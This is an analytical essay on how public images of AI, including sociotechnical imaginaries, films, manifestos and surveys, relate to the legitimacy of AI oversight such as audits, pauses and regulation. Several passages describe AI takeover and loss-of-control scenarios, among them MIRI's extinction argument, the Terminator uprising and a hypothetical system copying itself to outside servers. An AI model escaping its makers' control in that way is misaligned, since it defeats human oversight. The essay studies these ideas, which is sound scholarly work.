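# Public Images of AI and the Legitimacy of AI Oversight

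## What a social imaginary is and what makes oversight legitimate

A social imaginary is a picture of how society works and should work that many people share and mostly take for granted. Voters in a settled democracy, for example, take it for granted that the loser of an election should leave office, because they picture elections as the way power changes hands, and they act accordingly. People also form shared pictures of technologies. Many pictures of artificial intelligence (AI) appear in films, novels, government strategies and essays by the heads of AI companies, and they range from an age without disease to human extinction.

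A common claim is that public images of AI determine how much control over AI people will accept. On this view, people who imagine AI as a machine that will one day turn on its makers will accept inspections, pauses and strict laws, while people who imagine it as the next electricity will resent anyone who obstructs it. This is plausible, but writers use "imaginary", "oversight" and "accept" in different senses, and whether the claim holds depends a good deal on which senses are meant.

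### From Castoriadis to Jasanoff and Kim

The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis gave the noun "imaginary" much of its present sense in *The Imaginary Institution of Society*, which appeared in French in 1975. He held that practical needs never fully explain a society's institutions. People everywhere need food and shelter, but only some societies organise life around a particular god, or a nation, or economic growth. People invent these meanings collectively, and those who live by them usually forget this.

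The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor brought the idea closer to ordinary life. In *On Social Imaginary*, he describes a social imaginary as what makes sense of a society's practices and so makes them possible, rather than as a set of ideas. His main example is the modern belief in government by consent. In the seventeenth century Hugo Grotius, and then John Locke, described political society as an association of individuals with natural rights who come together for mutual benefit. Grotius wanted to remove excuses for rebellion, but Locke used much the same theory to justify revolution. At first only philosophers and jurists thought in these terms. Three centuries later whole populations do, and they have trouble seeing this as one possible arrangement among others. Taylor traces this change from theory to imaginary closely, but says explicitly that he is not explaining what caused it.

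In *Modern Social Imaginaries* (2004), Taylor describes the imaginary as the ways people "imagine their social existence, how they fit together with others". According to passages from the book quoted on the website In All Things, people carry this understanding in "images, stories, and legends", and it gives them "a widely shared sense of legitimacy". This early account already linked stories to legitimacy, though Taylor was writing about markets and self-governing peoples, not any particular technology.

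Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim extended the idea of a social imaginary to technology. They work in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for the forms of social life that a nation collectively imagines and then builds into its scientific and technical projects. Most scholars now quote Jasanoff's 2015 revision: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people expect to reach through science and technology. "Institutionally stabilized" is the hardest condition to meet, because laws, budgets or agencies must already support the vision. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, explains that the revision also covers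 visions held by companies, social movements and professional bodies, as well as states.

*Containing the Atom*, the 2009 study, compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American governments presented themselves as responsible regulators of a technology that might escape control and therefore needed "containment". South Korean governments pursued what Jasanoff and Kim call "atoms for development", treating reactors as a means of building the nation. The paper's notes show how far this went. A 1972 constitution, which President Park Chung Hee issued to extend his own rule, called for promoting science and technology as a means to economic development. The cap on liability for a nuclear accident was 3 billion won in 1975, about 6.2 million US dollars. The government had raised it to 50 billion won by 2001, still far below the American total of 10 billion dollars. When the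 government needed a site for nuclear waste, it offered the host region a 300 million dollar subsidy and the headquarters of the national nuclear company. Even many activists with anti-nuclear sympathies welcomed a plan to supply South Korean reactors to North Korea, because they hoped it would ease tension and hardship there.

Jasanoff and Kim conclude that the two imaginaries "underwrote" very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement, which is a weaker claim than saying they caused them. South Korea was under authoritarian rule for much of the period, and a comparison of two countries that differ in so many ways cannot isolate the effect of a shared picture. Scholars in this tradition do not usually try to isolate it. *Methodological Pointers*, a guide to studying imaginaries from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and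 Society, warns that interpretive comparison does not necessarily seek causal connections that hold across cases. Jasanoff and Kim also left mass media and popular culture out of the study, although they called the role of both critically important. The founding case for sociotechnical imaginaries is therefore about states and does not test how films or novels affect people's acceptance of a regulator.

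### Imaginary, narrative, frame, attitude, risk estimate

These five terms have different meanings, though writers on AI often use them interchangeably. The idea that an advanced AI system could escape its makers' control illustrates the differences.

As an *imaginary*, the idea comes as part of a larger picture: powerful AI is coming, it could run away, and competent authorities can keep it contained while everyone else enjoys the benefits. Legislators write the picture into statutes, governments fund testing institutes on the strength of it, and few people notice that one could think about the matter differently. (This is the American nuclear picture with a new technology in it.)

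A *narrative* is a particular story with actors, events and an outcome. One example is a film in which a laboratory's AI system copies itself to outside servers, an engineer notices, and the authorities cut the power in time. Many narratives share one imaginary, even though some contradict each other in the details.

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some features and leaves others out. An editor who covers the launch of a new AI model by asking whether it passed its safety tests is framing the launch as a matter of control. If a rival editor frames the same launch as a race between two companies, readers of that article may never think about control.

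An *attitude* belongs to one person. For example, a respondent might tell a pollster that she worries a great deal about AI getting out of hand. A *risk estimate* is a probability based on stated assumptions, such as a researcher's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that humans will permanently lose control by 2100. The researcher may well be calmer than the respondent and still want stricter rules, since a 5 per cent chance of that outcome is very high by the standards of fields such as aviation.

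Researchers distinguish imaginaries from frames and narratives in similar ways. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, a guide from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit and less tied to single issues than frames, and links them with active uses of state power. *Negotiating the future of AI*, a thesis by Richter (2026) whose chapter on the concept was co-written with Christian Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer, treats frames and narratives as forms of communication, whereas people also commit money and institutions to an imaginary. The distinction matters in practice, as Richter and the co-authors cite earlier work in which national AI strategies told very similar stories but expressed very different imaginaries.

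Jasanoff's definition of a sociotechnical imaginary covers only *desirable* futures, so a picture of AI catastrophe alone does not strictly qualify, although it can belong to a social imaginary in Taylor's sense. The containment picture does qualify because it combines the danger with a promise. Richter's chapter loosens the requirement by including futures that powerful actors invest in *preventing*, which seems sensible for AI.

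A story needs more than brief popularity to become an imaginary. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* is the standard example of one that succeeded. The Harvard guide to methods treats it as an emblem of technology out of control that still inspires new words such as "Frankenfoods". In autumn 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, each published an essay on the future that AI would bring. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) finds that both essays present the arrival of human-level AI as inevitable and each author's own firm as indispensable to its going well. Barkett calls the result a sociotechnical imaginary, but "vanguard vision", a term Barkett also uses, fits better because it refers to a future that a small elite close to the technology projects and that the wider public has not yet taken up. Some such visions never spread beyond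 a small group. Hendriks and colleagues cite research on technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air in Sweden, where experts and some policymakers backed a vision that failed to catch on in the wider society.

### Oversight, and the two senses of legitimacy

Oversight here means outside checks on the people who develop AI, so a company's own safety team does not count, however good it is. In an audit or safety evaluation, outsiders inspect a system or a company's practices and report what they find. A pause or slowdown temporarily stops or delays the training or release of systems. Binding regulation sets legal duties and penalties for breaching them. These three forms affect the public differently. Most people will never notice an audit, but a pause may keep them from getting a product they want. A law may do either, depending on its contents.

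Oversight can be legitimate in two senses. It has normative legitimacy if the power is rightful, whatever people believe, and sociological legitimacy if those subject to it believe it is rightfully exercised. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treats legitimacy as both descriptive and prescriptive. He illustrates the mixture with the biblical instruction to give Caesar what is Caesar's, which imposes a duty to obey but also presupposes that Caesar is not a robber.

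Erman and Furendal (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that good AI governance depends on its procedures as well as its outcomes. In a later chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) ask what governance should control and who should have a say in it. Polls cannot answer these normative questions, but polls and experiments can help assess the claim that public images decide the fate of oversight, because that claim is about sociological legitimacy.

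Sociologists have mostly followed Max Weber in asking why people obey. Weber argued that people in modern states obey largely because they believe rule-bound institutions are proper. They would pay any tax inspector who held the office, for example. David Beetham, a British political theorist, thought belief alone was not enough to make power legitimate. For Beetham, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, people can justify those rules by beliefs they share, and the governed show their consent through their actions. By this definition, polls, such as those asking whether people trust an institution, measure at most part of its legitimacy.

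The most important research for oversight is by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people more readily accept decisions that go against them when the procedure seems fair, even if they still dislike the outcome. A procedure seems fair when people have had a say, the authority appears neutral and treats them with respect, and someone explains the reasons in terms they can follow. Tyler's work deals largely with the police and the courts, where people meet the authority face to face. An AI developer whose product fails an inspection is in a similar position, but ordinary citizens will probably never deal with an AI regulator, and it is unclear how much of the effect applies to them.

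People can also grant legitimacy where a normative theorist would refuse it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) reports a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate to respondents, even when the policy was censorship of online speech. Fair treatment, in Tyler's sense, had a larger effect.

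### Why a well-behaved system can still lack legitimacy

Abiri, a legal scholar, uses these ideas to challenge a common assumption among engineers and regulators that the public will accept an AI system once it is safe and does what it should. Abiri observes that AI systems already exercise power when they rank what people read, sort job applicants and help officials decide on claims. Alignment is the question of whether such a system safely pursues the right objectives. A separate question is what right anyone had to set those objectives for everyone else. Answering the first question does not answer the second, so on Abiri's view even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

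Abiri's evidence is social media, where platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should make the rules of speech. Meta, the owner of Facebook, responded by setting up an Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions and issues reasoned opinions much as a court does. Abiri grants that such bodies can make moderation less arbitrary, but they cannot justify Meta's power to set the rules.

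The example is weaker than it looks, because wider access to publishing is hardly what alignment researchers mean by alignment, and many critics of the platforms complained about performance, including addictive design and the spread of falsehoods. Some of the backlash was therefore a response to products that worked badly for their users. The history does support the claim that being useful did not win the platforms public consent, but it does not show what would have happened to platforms that had behaved well.

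From this diagnosis Abiri derives three principles for lawmakers.

- *Integration*: the rules should come from a place that the political community already recognises as entitled to make rules, such as a legislature, an agency or an industry code under a regulator's supervision.
- *Familiarity*: officials should publish rules and reasons in forms that people in that country already know how to read and trust. Plain-language rulebooks belong here, and so do public records of what has changed and why.
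- *Contestation*: anyone whom a decision affects should be able to get a second look from an impartial reviewer, within a published deadline, with a remedy if the decision was wrong.

Abiri warns that all three can be done only for show. A firm may publish policies that constrain nothing, or run an appeals desk that never reverses a decision, and people who notice may trust the firm less than if it had done nothing.

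Abiri writes about the power that AI systems and their owners have over the public. The principles also apply to oversight, which is power over the owners, because an overseer also makes rules and unwelcome decisions. Suppose an auditor fails a new model and delays its release by half a year. Under the integration principle, it matters whether the auditor acts under a statute or under a contract with the company. The familiarity principle would favour a report in a form people know, perhaps that of an air-crash investigation, over a table of benchmark scores. The contestation principle would let the developer appeal, and might also let outsiders appeal if they think the auditor is too lenient. None of these principles refers to what people imagine AI to be. If Abiri and Tyler are right, an overseer could win acceptance from a public that is quite mistaken about AI, or lose it with a public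 that shares all of the overseer's fears.

Survey research tends to support the same view. In *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, Lünich and Starke (2026) review comparative studies of public attitudes to decisions that involve AI. They sort the criteria people use into input (who has a say), throughput (how the process runs) and output (what results). Judgements of legitimacy depend on perceived transparency, fairness, accountability, performance and the distribution of benefits, and they vary with culture, knowledge, values and trust. Communication environments also shape attitudes, so images of AI matter, but they are one influence among many. Lünich and Starke find that publics are ambivalent, and they give a warning similar to Abiri's, that superficial public involvement risks a backlash.

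### The chain from story to acceptance

Written out in full, the claim that public images decide the fate of AI oversight is a chain with five links.

1. *Shared story.* Many people picture AI as something that may escape human control.
2. *Perceived risk.* Because of that picture, they judge the danger to be serious.
3. *Support for a rule.* Because they see a danger, they favour, say, a law that requires outside safety tests before a company releases a powerful system.
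4. *Trust in the overseer.* They believe that the body which runs the tests is competent and honest.
5. *Acceptance.* When that body blocks a system they were looking forward to using, they abide by the decision.

The chain can break at any point. Someone may know every story about rebellious machines and regard them all as entertainment. Someone else may take the danger seriously but prefer research to regulation, or want the law but despise the agency that would apply it. The break before the last link, acceptance of an unwelcome decision, is the easiest to overlook, because survey respondents can support a rule without giving anything up. Pollsters who ask about safety tests rarely mention that the tests might delay a medical tool by a year. Most studies of public opinion on AI measure the first links, up to support for a rule, and far fewer measure trust in a named overseer. Researchers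 hardly ever observe whether people accept an unwelcome decision, although an overseer needs them to. Lünich and Starke list distinguishing between trust in governments, companies, scientific bodies and AI itself among the field's remaining tasks.

The links may also work in a different order. People who already trust a regulator may support a rule because that regulator proposes it. An imaginary in Taylor's sense could also affect acceptance directly, without first making people fear AI. For example, airline passengers rarely resent the official who grounds an aircraft, and few of them have calculated the odds of a crash. They grew up with a picture of flying in which somebody has that authority. If people came to accept AI oversight because of a similar picture, a study of their fears would miss the cause.

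All of the evidence shares a measurement problem, because imaginaries are collective and institutional, while surveys record individuals. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, answers the question of whether individuals can have imaginaries with "Not in the sense intended by this term". A person's vision becomes part of an imaginary only when others adopt it and people start working to make it real. So if 70 per cent of a sample say that they fear runaway AI, the pollster has found a widespread attitude. Whether it reflects an imaginary depends on things the survey doesn't measure, such as what institutions do and what everyone takes for granted.

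A picture that people fully take for granted is especially hard to detect by survey. Researchers usually look for a belief's effect by comparing people who hold it with people who do not, and when nearly everyone holds it, there is almost no one to compare them with. Experimenters can show half of their participants a film or a news article, but this varies only a few minutes' exposure to one narrative among people who have lived with the surrounding imaginary for decades. A null result would therefore be weak evidence about the imaginary, and a positive result might be no stronger.

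Scholars who study imaginaries directly have the opposite difficulty. They read laws, speeches and strategies, and the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard concedes that official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites. Barkett acknowledges that close reading of the two company essays cannot establish whether they persuaded audiences. Scholars also have no agreed procedure for deciding whether an imaginary is present. Richter and co-authors call the concept's translation into empirical work vague and note that it differs considerably between studies. Comparing countries comes closest to showing how imaginaries relate to institutions, because both vary from country to country, but there are few cases, and they differ in much besides how people imagine AI.

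## Studies of texts and images: the main stories told about AI

Researchers who study the stories people tell about AI mostly collect films, novels, manifestos, company essays or letters to a government and look for what recurs. This method can establish which stories are circulating, which is the first step from story to acceptance. It provides much weaker evidence about the later steps, although scholars who use it often write as if it covered those too.

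### How researchers read texts

Much of what a study finds depends on which texts it covers. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). Oldenburg and Papyshev read three texts for *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), and Barkett read two. A survey of 300 works can show that a theme is common, while a study of two or three can read them much more closely but leaves it hard to know whether they are typical or merely striking.

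The next step is coding, which means labeling passages according to a list of categories or questions. Oldenburg and Papyshev publish their questions, which include who wins and loses in an imagined future and whether its author treats AI's development as inevitable. Anyone can therefore ask the same questions of the same texts and compare answers. In larger projects, two people often code the texts separately and measure how far they agree, but Oldenburg and Papyshev report no such check. Computers can do some of the work. One analyst searched a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI.

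Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that attends to grammar and omissions as well as to claims. In his 2024 essay Sam Altman sums up decades of research in the words "deep learning worked". Barkett points out that nobody in this sentence does anything: no firm places a bet and no investor pays for it, so the technology seems simply to have happened. (Barkett calls the construction passive, which it isn't, but the people are certainly missing.)

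A careful reader can show that a text contains a claim, leaves something out or contradicts itself, but not how audiences understood it. A viewer of *The Terminator* may come away afraid of AI, afraid of nuclear war, or simply entertained by the car chases.

### Hopes that turn into fears

The largest effort to survey these stories was the AI Narratives project, which the Leverhulme Centre ran with the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Its four workshops, held between May 2017 and May 2018, brought together more than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and people from industry. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) summarises the discussions, which dealt mainly with the English-speaking West, particularly Britain. Participants found that popular portrayals focus on machines with bodies, tend to show either paradise or disaster,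 and come from a narrow range of storytellers.

Cave and Dihal sorted the extremes into four hopes, each with a parallel fear. The table gives a well-known film for each pair.

| Hope | Parallel fear | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people to live much longer | Inhumanity: they lose their identity in the process | *Transcendence* (2014): a dying scientist's wife has his mind copied into a computer, and a friend doubts that the result is still him |
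| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more | *WALL·E* (2008): robots do everything aboard a spaceship, and the passengers can barely walk |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires, including the desire for company | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: that power turns against them | *The Terminator* (1984): a defence network becomes self-aware and makes war on humanity |

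The hope and the fear in each pair concern the same kind of machine and differ in whether people stay in control of it. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces this to a conflict in what people want. They want machines that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", but the perfect servant or soldier would have to be clever enough to do everything a human can do, and a machine that clever would have a mind of its own. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy their makers. Cave and Dihal consider rebellion the most potent fear about AI. Storytellers have revived it for each new technology, from the murderous spaceship computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey* to the androids of *Westworld*.

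These stories favour oversight less clearly than one might expect, given that oversight is a way of keeping control. The machine that rebels in *The Terminator* belongs to the military, so a viewer persuaded by the film might want strict rules for AI companies, or might refuse to trust any government with AI. The system that harms the passengers in *WALL·E* does what they want and would probably pass a safety test. Someone who fears obsolescence might want better unemployment insurance and have no opinion about audits. "Fear of AI" therefore covers several worries that call for different policies, not all of which involve an overseer.

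The scheme has limits. Researchers who sort stories into opposites will tend to find opposites, and the pairs can overlap. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed a sample of the British public about the eight hopes and fears, but its wording for obsolescence accidentally included friendship and social life, which belong to alienation. The pairs also describe English-language stories in the West. The Royal Society's press release *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese fiction.

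Dark stories about AI do not necessarily reflect a dark public mood, because the number of films about murderous machines also depends on what is easy to write and safe to fund. The workshop participants pointed out that stories need conflict, and little happens in a perfect world. They added that studios like to finance films that resemble earlier successes, which helps to explain why a sixth *Terminator* was on its way 34 years after the first.

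The Royal Society nevertheless expects such stories to affect regulation, because policymakers may respond to stories that resonate with voters or come to believe the stories themselves. They could then stifle useful products with rules based on false fears, or leave a risky industry unregulated because of false hopes. This influence is plausible, but the report names no AI law that resulted from it.

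It draws its evidence from the recollections of people who had been at the forefront of debates about older technologies. Images of mushroom clouds shaped early thinking about nuclear power, and some participants thought the fear had done some good because it helped people working on the technology make safety a habit. Safety was only one issue in the dispute over genetically modified crops, where people also objected to multinational corporations and asked who would profit. If disputes over AI follow the same pattern, an inspector who certifies that a system is safe will address only some of the public's objections.

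The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre, which drew these lessons, call in their press release for more varied portrayals of AI in order "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". That is a respectable aim, and in their report they express concern about too little regulation as well as too much. Still, on this view, public demand for a pause would count as a problem if it came from exaggerated fears, and the workshops did not settle which fears are exaggerated.

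### Robots, brains and stock pictures

Editors have to choose a picture for nearly every article, which makes pictures a simpler case than plots. The workshop participants found that stock images of humanoid robots tend to show a white plastic man with Caucasian features, and connected this with a long history of racist ideas linking whiteness to intelligence. Film-makers make a machine's sex just as visible, giving it either the bulk of the Terminator or the conventional beauty of Ava, the android in *Ex Machina*. Ava's maker picks a man to judge her intelligence because the man will find her attractive.

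The report gives three reasons why imagined machines have bodies when most real AI systems have none. First, people regard themselves as the most intelligent animals and model other minds on their own. Second, they imagine machines in human jobs, and so in human shape. Third, films need actors. Novelists have more freedom, and some have used it. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, for example, describe a society governed by benevolent AIs spread across ships and habitats.

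According to the Royal Society, many British news outlets prefer to illustrate stories about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator. They do so mostly for economic reasons. Outlets need clicks to earn advertising money, and journalists on a deadline choose a familiar image from a small stock. The image suits some subjects, such as safety evaluations, worse than others, because a reader who sees a metal skeleton with a gun may wonder what an evaluation is supposed to achieve.

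The other popular stock image, a glowing blue brain made of circuits, has no body, gun or skin colour. But like the white robot, it leaves out the engineers, the company that pays them, the workers who label the data and the official who relies on the output, all of whom an overseer would have to question.

If editors use whatever pictures are at hand, better stock pictures, such as photographs of data centres or of a caseworker in front of a screen, could change the look of the news without anyone having to persuade the editors. This fits the Royal Society's general advice to widen the range of stories rather than try to control them. The old pictures may still be useful, because the same report suggests that researchers can use a familiar story as a hook and then explain why it is implausible, and that needs a picture people recognise.

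The effect better pictures would have on oversight is unclear, because criticism of the old ones is also based on the pictures themselves, not on studies of the people who see them. The objection to whiteness is stronger, because if nearly every picture of an intelligent machine has white features, that is a fault in the pictures whether or not it affects anyone's opinion of regulators.

### What oversight looks like in each story

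Regulators seldom appear in films about AI, but manifesto writers discuss them at length. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text from each of three camps. *The Problem* (2025) is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of human extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The last is the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members belong to a tradition of critical scholarship on the harms AI already causes. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the future the writers foresee, the social order and values they defend, the role they give science and technology, and how much room they see for human choice.

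MIRI foresees machines that surpass human intelligence, pursue their own goals and destroy humanity, perhaps as a side effect. Whoever controls such machines gains a temporary advantage, but the machines end up with the power. Humans also lose control of science once AI does the research. MIRI values safety and survival above all, and complains that AI laboratories do not take the problem seriously. People can still act, but they must do so soon and together, through an international agreement that includes an "off switch" for AI development. Oversight in this story is the power to stop AI development in an emergency. A few central authorities must hold that power, because the stop has to work everywhere.

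Andreessen fears stagnation. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem and that markets are how people take care of strangers. In his account, entrepreneurs and engineers drive progress, while regulators and sceptics hold it back. He sees science and technology as the glory of human ambition, and AI as a way to multiply human intelligence. He celebrates individual freedom, but Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that he treats only one outcome of it as good. In this story, oversight harms everyone by preventing growth.

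DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities, and wants people to be free to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it. It values solidarity and shared decisions, and insists that researchers pay the people who take part in their studies. It regards technology as thoroughly political, and expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities organise and resist. In this story, oversight corrects an injustice, and those who suffered it should take part in the oversight. This reading of oversight takes some extrapolation, because the DAIR passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote are mostly about how to do research rather than about regulators.

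MIRI and DAIR would both stop some systems from being built, so a poll about a ban might count their supporters together. But those supporters would probably not accept the same overseer. MIRI wants a central international authority with the power to halt AI development, which is the kind of remote expert body that DAIR distrusts. People can therefore support a rule without trusting whoever applies it, and in this case that gap comes from the stories themselves.

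Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude instead that all three camps are determinists, who treat the future as fixed unless the world adopts their remedy. This is an odd sort of determinism, because it allows the world's choices to change the outcome. A doctor who says that an untreated infection will kill the patient is not a fatalist, and MIRI would have no reason to call for a treaty if it thought the outcome was settled. The three texts do all present the current moment as decisive. People who write manifestos usually see their own time that way, and Oldenburg and Papyshev chose organisations that publish manifesto-style texts.

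Their own pragmatic proposal is to test policies in pilot schemes, keep a public record of the harm that AI systems do, and revise the rules in response. One objection is that some catastrophes cannot be observed until it is too late. They answer that nuclear regulators have kept updating their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But they concede that the comparison may fail, because a loss of control over AI might leave nobody a second chance, and they leave the question open. This is a fair but large concession, because much of the disagreement between MIRI and its critics is about whether society can safely learn from its mistakes with AI.

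The heads of AI companies tell a fourth story, in which oversight hardly comes up. Barkett finds the same four moves in Altman's and Amodei's essays.

1. *Self-exemption.* Amodei explains that he usually avoids talking about the benefits of AI, because company leaders who do so can sound like propagandists or prophets. He then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan and cures for most mental illness.
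2. *Inevitability.* Altman puts the "Intelligence Age" at the end of a series that begins with the Stone Age, as if it were simply next in line.
3. *Qualified acknowledgment.* Both men admit risks, and then fold them into an optimistic forecast.
4. *Implicit indispensability.* Neither mentions competitors, revenue or what he owes to investors. "We" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the firm, and the reader cannot always tell which.

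Together, these moves let a company appear to act on humanity's behalf. That makes outside control look strange, because regulators normally protect the public from private interests, and the company appears to have none. If the technology will cure the sick and enrich the poor, the burden of proof also shifts to those who want to slow it down, who must answer for the people who suffer in the meantime. In Barkett's reading, governments appear in Amodei's essay mainly as military and geopolitical instruments. Barkett would like to see forums where companies have to present their interests as their own, and where the pace of development is openly discussed as a choice.

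Barkett is convincing about what the essays omit but less convincing about their caveats. Because any careful writer hedges, Barkett checks whether the caveats narrow the claims that follow, and concludes that they don't. Yet Barkett also credits Amodei with a real attempt to list what limits even a very intelligent machine, such as the speed of experiments in the physical world, and listing those limits seems to narrow Amodei's claims.

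The choice of texts matters more, because both essays are about the benefits of AI. Barkett excludes other genres, such as testimony to legislatures, so that differences in genre don't affect the comparison. But company leaders have to talk about regulation when they testify. Altman testified to the US Congress on the risks of AI in May 2023, and a study that included such appearances might have found oversight more central to the story.

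Companies were among many kinds of organisation that replied when the European Commission invited comments on its draft AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Bakiner (2023), in *Pluralistic sociotechnical imaginaries in Artificial Intelligence (AI) law*, analysed 302 of the responses. As Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise the study, the respondents held competing pictures of what AI is and how it relates to society, politics and law; of how far law can or should steer technology; and of how much lawmakers should intervene in scientific and technical debates. Different kinds of stakeholder described their concerns differently, and they disagreed with the lawmakers about which features of AI should matter for regulation and about the best form of legal oversight.

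Bakiner's study draws on 302 texts, a far broader base than two or three, and the people who wrote them were trying to influence an actual law. They also chose to comment and had something at stake. A software company that pictures AI as an ordinary product may oppose strict rules because of that picture, or may have adopted the picture because it opposes strict rules, and its letter will read the same either way. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 although the people who had commented on the draft did not share one picture of AI, so a legislature can evidently introduce oversight without such agreement.

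### From texts to institutions

Much of this research is open to the objection that it asserts influence on the basis of texts alone. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence states that the way people talk about new technologies can significantly influence how they are regulated. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) applies Cave and Dihal's pairs to popular films and quotes two scholars of popular culture who write that "it seems reasonable to assume" that popular culture's messages influence us. That may be true, but it is still an assumption. Cave and Dihal say that portrayals form a backdrop against which people judge AI, but surveying more portrayals cannot confirm this.

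Scholars of imaginaries reply that institutions act on these visions whether or not the public shares them, so we should look for their influence in laws and budgets. Oldenburg and Papyshev give the example of the 2023 US executive order on AI, which singled out models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They see in this a belief that more computing means more danger. Their second example is a 2025 order on American leadership in AI, which treats development as a race that the United States must win, a view close to accelerationism.

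Studies of Europe and Canada report similar findings. In *AI policymaking as drama* (2024), Powell and McKelvey draw on their own experience of consultations in Britain and Canada, which they found were dominated by talk of inevitability and hype. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (2026), Oleart and Flores Moleón see a structural tension in the EU's approach, which combines the binding AI Act with a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

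These examples show that policies resemble visions, but not that the visions produced them. A threshold in computing operations may express a belief about danger, but it may also appeal to officials because they can measure it before a model is finished. The British AI Security Institute studies both loss of control and everyday harms such as bias, so Oldenburg and Papyshev match it to two camps. If almost any policy fits some vision, a fit is weak evidence that the vision shaped the policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and they recommend interviewing the people involved. Successive drafts of a law and records of who met whom would also help.

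Even if the reply is right, it changes the claim. Officials may well create an overseer by acting on a vision the public does not share, but then public images would not have decided the matter. The overseer would also start at a disadvantage. Suppose ministers who have read MIRI set up an agency with the power to halt the training of AI systems, in a country where most voters think of AI as a handy way to write emails. The agency would have its legal powers from the first day, but when it first used them to stop a popular product, it would have to explain to those voters what it was protecting them from.

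## Interviews and open questions: how people themselves picture AI

To find out which of these stories people have in mind, researchers have to ask them, preferably without suggesting the answer. Someone who ticks "AI may take over" on a questionnaire may never have had the thought before. Open questions and long interviews reduce that problem, but someone then has to sort many untidy answers into categories.

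### A British baseline

For *Scary Robots*, Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 British adults online, several years before the release of ChatGPT. They asked the roughly 85 per cent who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. Plausible definitions, about computers that think, learn or decide, made up 42 per cent of the answers, more than the researchers had expected. People with no idea presumably skipped the question, so the figures may overstate public understanding. A quarter of the answers mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. About 8 per cent expressed anxiety, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

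Respondents then read one-sentence versions of Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears. They said whether they had heard each one before, and rated on ten-point scales how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. The table includes only clear answers, meaning those in the three points at the relevant end of each scale.

| Narrative | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
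|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease (hope) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Most people who felt strongly about the other two hopes, smarter weapons and an AI that becomes "the perfect friend", viewed them negatively.

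People can fear an AI scenario that isn't a well-known story. Only a fifth of respondents had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but half were concerned once they read it. The overlap in wording between obsolescence and alienation may have raised the figure somewhat. This result fits poorly with the view that popular stories cause such fears. The uprising story also didn't spread quite as its critics assume. Tabloids use Terminator pictures especially often, yet 47 per cent of better-off respondents knew the story, compared with 39 per cent of those with lower incomes and less education.

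Almost 62 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and this did not depend on which narratives they had heard of. Asked why, about 30 per cent said nobody wants their opinion, and a similar share said they lacked the expertise. Others thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did. One respondent wrote that "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". That person would presumably welcome a strict law but doubt that it would be enforced effectively.

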